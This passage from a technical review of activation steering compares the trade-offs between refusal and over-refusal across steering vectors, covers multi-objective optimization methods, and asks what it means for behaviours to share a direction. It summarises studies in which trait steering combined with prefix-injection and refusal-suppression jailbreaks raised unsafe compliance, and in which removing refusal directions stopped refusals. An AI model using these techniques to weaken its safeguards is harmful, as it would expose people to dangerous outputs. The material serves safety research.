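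Few developers would want the coin toss, since an attacker could resend a request until the model answered it unsteered. They may reasonably exclude it from the allowed set, but they should state that exclusion with their claim, along with the vectors, layers, strengths and conditions the set includes.

### Do all refusal directions give the same trade-off?

Joad and colleagues conclude that steering along any of their refusal directions gives "nearly identical" trade-offs between refusal and over-refusal, although the directions themselves are distinct. The ranges across the 11 vectors on Gemma allow a check:

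| Strength | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89–97 | 20–29 |
| 30 | 91–99 | 38–82 |
| 60 | 94–100 | 47–100 |
| 100 | 98–100 | 88–100 |

The agreement at strength 100 is not informative, because the model refuses almost everything at that strength and any vector that made it do so would give the same numbers. Only the weaker settings can distinguish between the directions.

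At strength 30, the four vectors built from incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported and humanising requests made the model refuse 38 to 40 harmless prompts, while the seven built from safety-related refusals and XSTest made it refuse 56 to 82. Two vectors each made the model refuse 95 harmful prompts, but one made it refuse 38 harmless prompts and the other 65, a gap of about four standard errors. Two of the safety-related vectors, built from hate speech and from unqualified professional advice, each made the model refuse 98 harmful prompts, but the first made it refuse 65 harmless ones and the second 82.

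These gaps could still arise if the vectors had the same trade-off, because one vector may take the model further along the same curve at a given strength. The XSTest vector went from 24 harmless refusals at strength 10 to 65 at strength 30, while its harmful refusals stayed at about 95. At some strength in between, it probably came close to the humanising vector's results at strength 30, which were 95 harmful refusals and 38 harmless ones.

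It is fairer to compare settings with similar over-refusal, whatever their strength. Six settings refused between 65 and 71 harmless prompts and between 95 and 100 harmful ones. With 100 prompts, chance could plausibly produce that difference in harmful refusals, particularly between the highest and lowest of six settings. The sweep therefore gives no firm evidence that one direction has a better trade-off than another.

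It could not have detected a modest advantage, though. Every setting refused at least 89 harmful prompts, which left little room for differences. Reliably distinguishing a 95% refusal rate from a 98% one would take roughly 600 harmful prompts per setting, if each setting had its own prompts. That difference matters to a safety team because a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests answers five in a hundred, while one that refuses 98% answers two.

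An appendix to the paper is more careful than the abstract. It describes the near-identical behaviour as the high-strength limit of curves that "remain distinguishable at moderate strength", which fits the data. The vectors are clearly not interchangeable at a fixed strength, but it is still an open question whether they make different trade-offs possible.

### The unsteered baseline

The sweep also doesn't show whether steering improved Gemma at all. The 50% baseline comes from how Joad and colleagues chose their prompts, and they report no measured result for Gemma at strength 0.

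If the 50% figures are right, strength 10 raised harmful refusals from 50% to about 94% and cut harmless refusals from 50% to about 23%. All 11 settings at that strength would then dominate the unsteered model. It would be surprising if steering towards refusal made a model answer more harmless requests, and it would contradict the paper's account, in which both rates start at 50% and rise with strength.

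Other results in the paper give conflicting evidence about the baseline. When the researchers steered with autoencoder features on the same test set, the weakest setting produced 54 to 69 refusals of harmful prompts and 44 to 52 of harmless ones, as expected from a baseline near 50%. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, they did measure strength 0, and found refusal rates of 44% for harmful prompts and 26% for harmless ones on a set they also describe as evenly balanced. The Llama figures are also inconsistent with each other, since the paper reports an accuracy of 71% for that row, but its formula and the two refusal rates give 59%.

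The stated rule was to choose the smallest strength at which the model refused at least 90% of harmful prompts in a validation set while over-refusal stayed below a threshold. This rule gave a strength of 60 for Gemma, but in the sweep, 10 of the 11 vectors had already passed 90% at strength 10, with far less over-refusal. The discrepancy may arise because the weak settings ran on different prompts from the rest of the experiments, or because the labels used to balance the test set do not match the classifier's.

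The meaning of the six points depends on how often Gemma refuses each group without steering. If unsteered Gemma really refuses half of each group, light steering is a large improvement on both measures. If it already refuses about 94 harmful prompts and 20 harmless ones, light steering achieves almost nothing and stronger steering mostly adds over-refusal. In that case, full-strength steering, which leaves accuracy at 50%, would be a heavy loss rather than having no net effect. Raj avoids this uncertainty by including strength 0 among the allowed settings, so the unsteered model can be chosen if no steering is worthwhile. For Gemma, running the same 200 prompts once without steering and scoring the answers with the same classifier would resolve the uncertainty.

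## Methods for finding and comparing trade-offs

Comparing the 44 steered versions of Gemma by dominance narrows them to six, but it doesn't help a developer choose among the six or find a better one. Multi-objective optimization, the mathematics of handling several goals at once, has methods for both. The simplest methods combine the separate scores into one number (scalarization) and then search for the setting with the best number.

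The formulas are simpler if higher is better on every score, so compliance, the share of harmless prompts the model didn't refuse, replaces over-refusal. The six points, written as (share of harmful prompts refused, compliance), are (0.94, 0.80), (0.95, 0.78), (0.96, 0.76), (0.97, 0.73), (0.99, 0.44) and (1.00, 0.34).

### Weighted sums

The most common scalarization multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

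score = w × safety + (1 − w) × compliance

The accuracy that Joad and colleagues report is a weighted sum with w = 0.5, because half of their 200 prompts are harmful and half harmless. Of the 44 settings, (0.94, 0.80) has the highest accuracy, 0.87.

A developer who cares more about safety can raise its weight. If safety weighs five times as much as compliance, (0.97, 0.73) scores highest, and if it weighs twenty times as much, (1.00, 0.34) does. But (0.99, 0.44) doesn't score highest at any weight. It beats (0.97, 0.73) only if safety weighs more than 14.5 times as much as compliance, because it has 2 points more safety and 29 points less compliance. It beats (1.00, 0.34) only if safety weighs less than 10 times as much, because it has 1 point less safety and 10 points more compliance.

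The straight line from (0.97, 0.73) to (1.00, 0.34) passes through (0.99, 0.47), three points of compliance above the setting that the weighted sum missed. The frontier falls below this line there, and maximizing a weighted sum never selects a point below such a line. The random mixtures of two settings described earlier lie on the same line, which is why one of them could beat the missed setting.

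Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, gave a geometrical argument for this already well-known failure. Weighted sums reach every part of a frontier only if it bulges outward. Das and Dennis also explained why evenly spaced weights usually give unevenly spaced points, even on frontiers that do bulge outward. On the Gemma data, the nine weights w = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 select (0.94, 0.80) six times, (0.96, 0.76) once and (0.97, 0.73) twice. The setting that refuses every harmful prompt appears only when w exceeds about 0.93, so a developer who tried just those nine weights would miss it.

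The dent in the Gemma data may be noise, since it is three points deep and the standard error of a compliance rate of 0.44 on 100 prompts is about five points. But a real dent would cause the same failure, and a developer who uses only weighted sums could not detect it.

Weighted sums are common in steering research. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) chose its layers and strength on 132 scenarios by adding half the score for logical quality to half the gain in agreement with a person's values. *SAE-SSV* (2025) trains a steering vector on a single loss with terms for the target behaviour, fluent text and a small number of active features. The effect of equal weights depends on how much each score varies. In the Gemma sweep, refusal of harmful prompts varies by 11 points and compliance by 80, so with equal weights the result depends almost entirely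 on compliance.

### Limits in place of weights

A developer may find it hard to say how many harmless refusals one prevented harm is worth, and easier to say how much loss is too much. The constraint method starts from that limit. It maximises one score and only requires the others to stay within bounds:

maximise safety, subject to capability loss ≤ limit

The method is usually credited to Haimes and colleagues' *On a Bicriterion Formulation of the Problems of Integrated System Identification* (1971). Assogba and colleagues applied the same idea to look for the safest setting that lost no more than 10 points on any of three measures, and Raj also uses capability limits. Joad and colleagues didn't measure capability in the Gemma sweep, but a limit on over-refusal works the same way. With a limit of 60%, the safest setting is (0.99, 0.44), the one that no weighted sum could select.

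Changing the limit step by step traces the frontier. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026), a paper on automatic control, states that for this to work well, the limits must cover the attainable range densely and the optimizer must find the true best setting for each one. The number of problems to solve grows quickly with the number of limited scores. For example, ten limits on each of three scores make 1,000 combinations. If the developer has already measured every setting, applying new limits to the results takes almost no computation.

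Several settings can tie when a developer maximizes refusal of harmful prompts under a limit on over-refusal. With a limit of 97%, three of the Gemma settings refuse all 100 harmful prompts, and they refuse 66, 96 and 97 harmless ones. All three solve the problem as stated, so the developer has to add a rule that prefers the lowest over-refusal.

When the steering vector itself is the thing to be optimised, there is no finished list of settings to filter. The Lagrangian form handles this by turning the limit into a penalty whose weight, λ, changes during the search:

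adjusted score = safety − λ × (over-refusal − limit)

The optimizer improves the adjusted score and then checks whether over-refusal exceeds the limit. If it does, the optimizer raises λ. Otherwise it lowers λ, though never below zero. Li and Kasneci train their constrained ablation this way in *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), because fixed weights would have required hand-tuning two coefficients for every vector and strength. They allow no increase in refusals of harmless prompts, and they chose by trial how much of the vector's intended effect could be lost.

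For any fixed λ, the adjusted score is still a weighted sum, so dents cause problems here too. Suppose an optimizer chooses among the six Gemma points with over-refusal limited to 60%. While λ is small, it picks (1.00, 0.34), which breaks the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 1/13, it switches to (0.97, 0.73), which is far inside the limit, so λ falls again. The optimizer alternates between these two points and never picks (0.99, 0.44), the best setting that meets the limit. Li and Kasneci acknowledge that their problem is nonconvex, so their procedure doesn't guarantee the best vector or even one that meets the limits exactly.

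Several steering methods limit a quantity that is computable while the model runs. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) picks the largest strength that keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to their unsteered values. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) steers as strongly as possible while keeping the activation within the range seen in examples of the target behaviour, a problem with an exact solution. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) suggests first finding the strength at which the text breaks down, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps prediction error under a threshold. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) instead fixes how closely the activation must align with the target direction and minimises the change along other meaningful directions.

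These limits take little compute to check, but they protect capability or safety only to the extent that the computed quantity tracks it. Goyal and Daumé's steered models lost jailbreak resistance even where capability barely changed, and the same loss could occur when next-token probabilities on ordinary text shift only slightly.

### Chebyshev scalarization

A different way of combining scores can reach settings in a dent. The developer names a target, usually the best imaginable value of each score, and measures how far each score falls short. Chebyshev scalarization multiplies each shortfall by a weight and keeps only the largest:

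score = the larger of w₁ × (1 − safety) and w₂ × (1 − compliance)

Each setting's score is its largest weighted shortfall from the target, so lower is better. With a target of (1, 1) for safety and compliance and weights of 30 and 1, the setting (0.97, 0.73) has weighted shortfalls of 0.90 and 0.27, so it scores 0.90. The setting (1.00, 0.34) scores 0.66, and (0.99, 0.44) has the best score of the three, 0.56. Unlike a weighted sum, which lets a large gain on one objective make up for a loss on another, this method doesn't let extra compliance make up for a large safety shortfall.

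The table gives the range of weight ratios (safety weight divided by compliance weight) over which each method selects each of the six points.

| Harmful refused | Harmless answered | Weighted sum, ratio | Constraint, over-refusal limit | Chebyshev, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.80 | below 2 | 20–21% | below 3.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.78 | tie at 2 | 22–23% | 3.7–4.8 |
| 0.96 | 0.76 | 2–3 | 24–26% | 4.8–6.8 |
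| 0.97 | 0.73 | 3–13 | 27–55% | 6.8–18.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.44 | none | 56–65% | 18.7–66 |
| 1.00 | 0.34 | above 13 | 66% or more | above 66 |

The second row never wins a weighted sum outright because it lies exactly on the line between its neighbours.

According to *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024), most scalarizations aren't guaranteed to find every point on a frontier, but Chebyshev's is. However, its score has sharp corners wherever the largest shortfall switches from one objective to another, which makes gradient-based training awkward. The paper's smooth version rounds off these corners. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for training decision-making policies with several goals, compared scalarizations on frontiers with deep dents and found the smooth version the most robust. The best attainable value of each score is often unknown in practice,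 so the benchmark uses a running estimate. This is hardly a problem for refusal rates, which can't exceed 100%, but a developer would have to guess the best attainable perplexity or reward model score.

### The "overall" score in steering benchmarks

AxBench, a benchmark that compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning, summarises each response in a single number. A language model grades the response from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expresses the target concept (C), how relevant it is to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

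overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is zero if any grade is zero. This is another scalarization, stricter than an average because a low grade lowers the score more than a high grade raises it. A method therefore can't win with fluent text that ignores the concept or with gibberish that repeats it.

The overall score still doesn't show which grade was low. A relevant, fluent answer that only half expresses the concept gets 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the other grades, which gives an overall score of 1.5. A fluent answer that fully expresses the concept but barely addresses the question also scores 1.5. A relevant, fluent answer that lacks the concept scores 0, and so does nonsense. The last two outcomes are very different for a safety team, because the model remains usable if the vector does nothing but not if it produces nonsense.

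The overall score also leaves out everything except its three ingredients. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B and added measures of knowledge, mathematics, jailbreak resistance, social bias and truthfulness. One of the methods, A-PSR, learns a direction and varies its strength from token to token. It beats a prompting baseline on AxBench's overall score. The separate grades for the 2B model, on the same 0-to-2 scale, give a fuller picture:

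| Change from the unsteered model | Prompting | A-PSR |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in concept expression | 0.96 | 1.31 |
| Loss of relevance | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Loss of fluency | 0.01 | 0.07 |

A-PSR expresses the concept more strongly but loses over four times as much relevance, so neither method dominates the other on these grades. Across the wider set of measures, Yang and colleagues found no activation steering method that had a stronger effect than prompting without larger side effects. They measure side effects with a weighted sum, averaging eleven losses with equal weights, and report that rankings differ from one side effect to another.

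Each method's strength is also chosen to maximise the overall score in the tests on other languages and smaller training sets. A developer who cares about jailbreaks might pick a different strength, which could change how the methods compare.

### Comparing whole sets of settings

Scalarization ranks individual settings. To compare two methods over their full range, researchers often use hypervolume, the size of the region that a set of points dominates. With two scores, each point dominates the rectangle between itself and a reference point, which represents the worst result worth counting. The hypervolume is the area that these rectangles cover together.

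With the reference at (0, 0), the area for the six Gemma points is

0.94 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.78 + 0.01 × 0.76 + 0.01 × 0.73 + 0.02 × 0.44 + 0.01 × 0.34 ≈ 0.787

The first term is the area of the rectangle for (0.94, 0.80), and each later term is the area of the strip that the next point adds. According to *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013), hypervolume is popular mainly because a set of points that dominates another always has a larger hypervolume, which no other common measure guarantees. But a set with a larger hypervolume doesn't necessarily dominate the other, since it can be better in one region and worse in another.

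The rectangle from the origin to (0.94, 0.80) makes up 96% of the total area of 0.787, and removing the point (0.99, 0.44) would lower the total by only 0.002. The origin is a poor reference point here because it gives credit for refusing the first 90% of harmful prompts, which nearly every setting does.

Moving the reference can reverse a ranking. Take two of the vectors in the sweep, one built from incomplete requests and one from requests with safety concerns, each at its four strengths:

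| Reference point | Incomplete requests | Safety concerns |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.757 | 0.717 |
| (0.9, 0) | 0.037 | 0.060 |

Measured from the origin, the vector built from incomplete requests has the larger area, because its best setting answers 80 harmless prompts. If the minimum is refusing 90% of harmful prompts, the safety vector has the larger area, because its best settings refuse 97 and 99 harmful prompts. Both results are correct, but a paper that reports hypervolume without its reference point leaves out part of the definition. The developer's minimum acceptable scores are a sensible reference point, best fixed before seeing the results.

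### How many settings a search has to cover

All these methods need measured settings, which most steering papers get from a grid. The full grid in *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) has 22 layers and 5 strengths for one vector type, or 110 runs for each behaviour and model. Using Joad and colleagues' 11 directions would bring that to 1,210. Adding five conditions for applying the vector, such as always applying it or applying it only when a detector's score passes one of four thresholds, would bring it to 6,050. With 200 prompts per setting, the model would have to generate 1.21 million answers. With the 600 harmful prompts needed to tell a 95% refusal rate from a 98% one, and as many harmless ones, the total would be over 7 million.

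A grid search on a larger model has more settings to test, and each test takes longer. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) swept all 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B, with five to seven strengths for each of its methods. Studies usually keep other choices fixed. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) lists 14 adjustable parameters in its steering pipeline and varies two in its main experiments. Testing two values of each parameter would mean 16,384 combinations.

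In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), judging answers cost about $0.10 per 1,000 calls to a judge model, so judging 1.21 million answers would cost $121. Generating the answers took most of the computing time. The project tested and rejected 211 configurations using 30 answers each, or 6,330 in total. That is enough to rule out a very poor configuration, but with 30 answers the standard error of a rate near 50% is about nine percentage points, far too large to rank configurations close to the frontier.

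One way to save runs is to predict which layers are worth testing. Hundia and colleagues use the two sets of activations from which they build the steering vector. They project each set onto the vector and measure how well the sets separate:

d′ = |mean₁ − mean₂| / √((variance₁ + variance₂)/2)

Ranking the layers by d′ takes no extra runs of the model, and steering only at the top three reduces 110 runs to 15. On multiple-choice tests of five behaviours in three models, those 15 runs recovered a median of 97% of the improvement from the full grid. With free-form answers, the median was 90% to 100%, depending on how the vector was built. The shortcut did worst on hallucination, where Gemma 2 9B reached 76% accuracy compared with 96% at the best layer.

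For safety work, d′ is limited because it predicts the strength of the intended effect but doesn't measure side effects. Steering at two different layers may induce refusal equally well but reduce mathematical performance by different amounts. A search restricted to high-d′ layers could therefore miss part of the frontier, but the experiments didn't test whether it does.

### Evolutionary, Bayesian and gradient-based search

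An adaptive search uses the results so far to decide what to test next. Few papers from 2025 and 2026 apply one to the trade-off between safety and usefulness in steering, and the closest examples mostly serve other purposes.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of settings and improves it over many rounds. The best-known version for several objectives is NSGA-II, which sorts the population into fronts. The non-dominated settings form the first front, the settings that become non-dominated once those are removed form the second, and so on. In the Gemma sweep, the first four fronts contain six, eight, five and six settings. To keep half of the 44 settings, NSGA-II takes all 19 from the first three fronts and chooses three more from the fourth. It chooses those whose scores are far from their neighbours' scores, a rule known as crowding distance, which keeps the population spread out. It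 then creates new settings from the survivors, for instance by combining one setting's layer with another's strength and changing a value at random.

This search never adds the scores together, so it can keep settings in a dent in the frontier. However, it needs many evaluations. Chance also affects the result, so *Evaluating the effectiveness, reliability and efficiency of a multi-objective sequential optimization approach* (2025), a study of building design, ran NSGA-II 20 times. If the scores are noisy, a setting that did well by luck may survive round after round unless the search tests it again.

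*Searching for Task-Specific Vision Paths* (2026) uses an NSGA-II-style search to choose which blocks of a vision-language model to skip. This changes the model's internal computation without adding a steering vector. Up to half of the search's starting population comes from earlier results, and a steering search could likewise start from high-d′ layers. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) evolves gating networks that combine parts of a language model according to different preferences. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) tunes a small adapter on a robot's control model with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that optimizes a single score. The score rewards a style of movement and penalizes success rates below a minimum.

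Bayesian search is designed for cases where each test takes a lot of time or computation. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict the scores of untested settings, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. It then tests the most promising setting. With several objectives, this can be the setting with the largest expected increase in hypervolume. *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (Daulton et al., 2021) adapts this approach to noisy measurements. Its method treats the current frontier as uncertain too, so a lucky score doesn't become a fixed standard for later settings. It also proposes several tests at once, which a developer can run in parallel on separate processors.

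Bayesian search suits steering in principle, because a setting has few parameters and every score comes from a limited number of prompts. Two papers have already applied it to model internals. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses it to tune an intervention on refusal directions. *BOReFT* (Agarwal, Angell and colleagues, 2026) trains a compact space of interventions on a model's activations and searches it for good outputs in a word-guessing game and in molecule design. Neither paper maps a frontier between safety and usefulness.

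If the developer can compute how each loss changes with each number in the steering vector, a gradient-based method can adjust all the numbers together. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which it rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers it. In a toy example, the vector has two numbers, the safety loss has gradient (2, 0), and the usefulness loss has gradient (−1, 1). A small step along (−2, 0) lowers the safety loss fastest but raises the usefulness loss.

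Multiple-gradient descent looks for a step that helps both. It considers every weighted average of the gradients and picks the shortest. Here that is

0.4 × (2, 0) + 0.6 × (−1, 1) = (0.2, 0.6)

A small step along (−0.2, −0.6) lowers both losses at the same rate. *Feedback Control for Multi-Objective Graph Self-Supervision* (2026) gives the general result that a small step against the shortest average improves every objective unless that average is zero. In that case, called Pareto stationarity, no direction improves all the objectives at once, to a first approximation. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) compares this method with simpler ones for training on many languages, including plain averaging, which may improve one loss at another's expense.

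Using the method on a steering vector would require losses that change smoothly, such as the probability of a refusal, because a count of refused prompts has no useful gradient. Each run would give only one point, so tracing a frontier would take many runs from different starting vectors. Pareto stationarity is also a local property. If the usefulness gradient were (−1, 0), directly opposite the safety gradient, the shortest average of the two would be zero, and no small change to the vector would improve both safety and usefulness. A large change, or a vector at another layer, might still improve both.

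## What it means for two behaviours to share a direction

Steering towards refusal often changes other behaviours, and researchers commonly explain this by saying that the behaviours share a direction. Whether a better vector could avoid the side effect depends on what sharing a direction means. Researchers use the phrase for at least four findings: two steering vectors point in similar directions, two behaviours depend on overlapping sets of directions, their vectors contain the same sparse features, or steering one behaviour changes the other. Two behaviours can share a direction in one sense but not in another.

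### Cosine overlap

The cosine measures how similar the directions of two vectors u and v are, whatever their lengths:

cosine = (u · v) / (length of u × length of v)

The dot product u · v multiplies the vectors number by number and adds the results. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. It also measures how much two directions overlap, so if their cosine is 0.4, moving an activation 10 units along one moves it 4 units along the other.

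In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even 0.1 is far more than chance would produce. But the way researchers make steering vectors can also create a large cosine. Suppose two difference-in-means vectors both start from the average activation on the same harmless prompts and end at the averages for two kinds of refused prompt. If the two refused averages are as far from each other as each is from the harmless average, the three points form an equilateral triangle, so the angle between the vectors is 60 degrees and their cosine is 0.5.

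### Overlapping subspaces and common features

A behaviour may depend on several directions. All the combinations of those directions make up a subspace, such as a plane for two directions. To measure how much of a vector u lies in a subspace, you project it. If the subspace's directions v₁, v₂ and so on are at right angles and have length 1, the projection is

Pu = (u · v₁)v₁ + (u · v₂)v₂ + …

The length of Pu divided by the length of u is 1 if u lies entirely in the subspace and 0 if u is orthogonal to it.

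The subspaces for two behaviours can overlap even when the vectors found for them have a cosine of zero. Suppose a space has three axes, where shifts along axes 1 and 2 change refusal and shifts along axes 2 and 3 change arithmetic. A researcher who finds the refusal vector (1, 0, 0) and the arithmetic vector (0, 0, 1) will measure a cosine of 0. With other examples, the researcher might have found the refusal vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). Its cosine with the arithmetic vector is also 0, but its projection onto the arithmetic subspace has length 0.8, so adding it would change arithmetic.

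Sparse autoencoders let researchers compare two vectors by their features. The vectors overlap if the same features contribute to both, though this overlap may not show up in the cosine. For example, if d₁ and d₂ are the directions of two features, at right angles and of length 1, the vectors 2d₁ + d₂ and d₁ − 2d₂ contain the same features but have a cosine of 0. Different features also sometimes have similar directions, and two vectors built from such features can have a high cosine with no feature in common. The measured overlap also depends on the autoencoder and on how many top features the researcher counts.

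### Causal transfer

A developer mostly cares whether steering one behaviour changes another. Raj defines this transfer as a difference between two measurements:

transfer from A to B = (score for B while steering A) − (score for B without steering)

Transfer can be one-sided. Steering A may change B while steering B leaves A alone, whereas the cosine is the same in both directions.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, uses an approximation for small shifts that explains why cosine and transfer can disagree:

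change in B ≈ strength × (g · v)

Here v is the vector being added and g is the gradient of B's score, the direction in which a small shift raises the score fastest. The transfer therefore depends on the angle between v and g. B's own steering vector doesn't appear in the formula and may point in a different direction from g.

Suppose a toy model's activation has two coordinates and its tendency to refuse is their sum, so the gradient of refusal is g = (1, 1). A researcher has found the refusal vector (1, 0). Adding (0, 1) raises refusal as much as adding (1, 0) does, even though the cosine between them is 0. The vector (1, −1) has a cosine of 0.71 with the refusal vector, but adding it leaves refusal unchanged.

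### Unrelated traits and the refusal direction

The clearest evidence that cosine similarity can predict a side effect comes from *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. The researchers made contrastive activation addition vectors for nine traits, none of which is about refusing requests. The traits include flattery, openness, a preference for quick rewards, self-awareness as an AI and opposition to LGBTQ rights. They added the vectors to six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and counted how many of 100 harmful requests got an unsafe answer.

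They sent the requests in plain form and with two simple jailbreaks: an instruction to start the answer with a compliant sentence (prefix injection) and an instruction not to apologise or use words such as "cannot" (refusal suppression). Steering usually changed attack success by less than 15 percentage points on plain requests, but with a jailbreak, steering some traits raised it by more than 30. In Qwen2.5 14B, the average change across all traits and strengths was 3 points on plain requests, 21 with prefix injection and 16 with refusal suppression.

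A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of the effect of steering towards it. Steering towards flattery tended to make the models comply more often, perhaps unsurprisingly. But steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them safer, which is harder to explain from the trait itself.

The cosine with the refusal direction was a much better guide. For each vector, the researchers computed how fast attack success rose with strength:

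slope = (attack success at 1.5 − attack success at −1.5) / 3

For each model, they then fitted a straight line to the nine vectors' slopes and cosines. The table gives R², the share of the variation in slope that the line accounts for.

| Model | Plain requests | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
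| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Steering vectors that pointed away from the refusal direction raised attack success, and those that pointed towards it reduced attack success. The one exception was the smallest Qwen model under prefix injection, probably because steering changed attack success there by only 1.4 points on average, which left almost no effect to predict.

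The researchers fitted each line to nine points and didn't test it on new traits, so the figures probably overstate how well the cosine would predict the effect of a tenth vector. The lines also differ greatly between models. Under prefix injection, a cosine higher by 0.1 went with a fall in attack success of about 4 points per unit of strength in Llama 2 7B and about 19 in Qwen2.5 32B. The researchers conclude that larger models are more sensitive to this overlap. Within the Qwen family, the line gets steeper with size under both jailbreaks, but plain requests show no such trend between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Unequal vector lengths could also contribute to the differences between models, since a strength of 1 isn't an equally large push in every model.

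The same overlap affected harmless requests. In the Qwen models, strengthening the self-awareness vector, which points away from the refusal direction, reduced over-refusal. The vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which points towards the refusal direction, increased over-refusal sharply. At least for these two traits, steering that made the models safer against jailbreaks also tended to make them less useful.

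A strong correlation doesn't show that the refusal direction itself causes the change. When the researchers projected that direction out of the trait vectors, the average change in attack success shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. They suggest that safety also depends on other directions, or that later layers rebuild the removed component. Both explanations are compatible with the high R² values. If vectors that oppose the refusal direction tend to oppose other safety directions in proportion, their cosine with the refusal direction will track the combined effect of all these directions.

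### Other pairs of behaviours

Raj tested whether cosine predicts transfer more generally, using seven behaviours: flattery, refusal, hallucination, acceptance of correction, survival instinct, preference for quick rewards and coordination with other AIs. Raj steered each behaviour and measured the other six, for 42 ordered pairs. Repeating this at seven depths in each of four models gave 1,176 measurements. The added vector was always a fifth of the typical activation length at that layer, so stronger steering couldn't explain larger effects.

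Each behaviour's score was the probability that the model gave to the matching answer in a two-way choice. Raj ranked the pairs by cosine and by transfer, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The correlation averaged 0.290 across the four models and ranged from 0.214 to 0.372. Shuffling the behaviours' labels almost never produced a correlation that high, so the relationship is real but weak.

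Raj then correlated the absolute values of the cosine and the transfer. The correlation fell to 0.042, indistinguishable from zero. A positive cosine therefore made it somewhat more likely that steering one behaviour would raise the other, but the size of the cosine did not predict the size of the effect.

This relationship is far weaker than the one with the refusal direction, although the experiments had a lot in common. Six of Raj's seven behaviours were among the nine traits in the jailbreak study, and both studies included Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The difference has several possible explanations.

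The effects Raj had to predict were much smaller than those in the jailbreak study. The average transfer, ignoring sign, was about 3.6 percentage points at the most responsive depth, 42% of the way through the model, and between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the other six depths. Sampling error can change the ranking of effects that small. The jailbreak study steered each model at one layer, chosen because steering worked well there, and its effects reached tens of points.

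Transfer can also be one-sided, which limits how well the cosine can predict it. Each pair of behaviours has one cosine but two transfers, one each way between them, and no function of the cosine can predict both if they differ.

The most interesting difference is in the reference vector. The jailbreak study compared each trait with a refusal direction selected by testing. The researchers took one candidate per layer and kept those that caused refusals when added and barely changed answers to harmless prompts when removed. From these, they chose the one whose removal most reduced refusals. In terms of Duan's approximation, a direction that passes this test probably lies fairly close to g. Raj compared behaviours' ordinary difference-in-means vectors, which separate two sets of answers but needn't point in the direction that changes the behaviour fastest. If this explanation is right, a cosine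 is informative when one of the two vectors is known to control the behaviour, and much less so otherwise. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by making both comparisons on the same measurements.

### Eleven directions and a common core

Refusal involves many directions. Joad and colleagues made 11 vectors from different kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B. Pairs of these vectors typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly at right angles. The vectors fell into two clusters, one for safety and content policy and the other for requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Most of the vectors were made using the same pool of harmless prompts, so by the triangle argument, a cosine near 0.5 is weak evidence that two kinds of refusal have something specific in common.

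The sparse features give better evidence of that. Joad and colleagues compared the features that best separated refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. A small core ranked highly across the different kinds of refusal, while many others appeared in only one or a few. The core features responded to things like illegal content, disinformation and requests that break a policy. The others were specific to a topic or a style of refusal, such as legal disclaimers or a curt "I don't understand".

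The researchers also rebuilt each direction from its highest-ranked features, and the result had an average cosine of 0.85 to 0.97 with the original, so a few features account for most of each direction. Each direction was rebuilt from its own list of features, so the case for a common core still depends on the overlap between the lists. Some of the shared features also had different meanings in different settings. An automatic labelling method described them as being about harm when it was given one dataset's prompts and about missing capabilities when it was given another's.

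The common core may explain why adding any of the 11 vectors pushed the models towards refusing nearly everything. Removing them gave a very different result. The table shows the percentage of refused harmful prompts that the model stopped refusing after the researchers projected out one direction. The mixed direction comes from prompts pooled from all 11 kinds of refusal.

| Model | Single-category directions (lowest to highest) | Mixed direction |
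|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.9–73.5 | 87.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1–39.1 | 69.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0–14.1 | 81.1 |

In Gemma, each category's direction was necessary for at most a small part of the refusals, but one mixed direction accounted for most of them. So whether two kinds of refusal causally share a direction can depend on whether the researcher adds or removes it.

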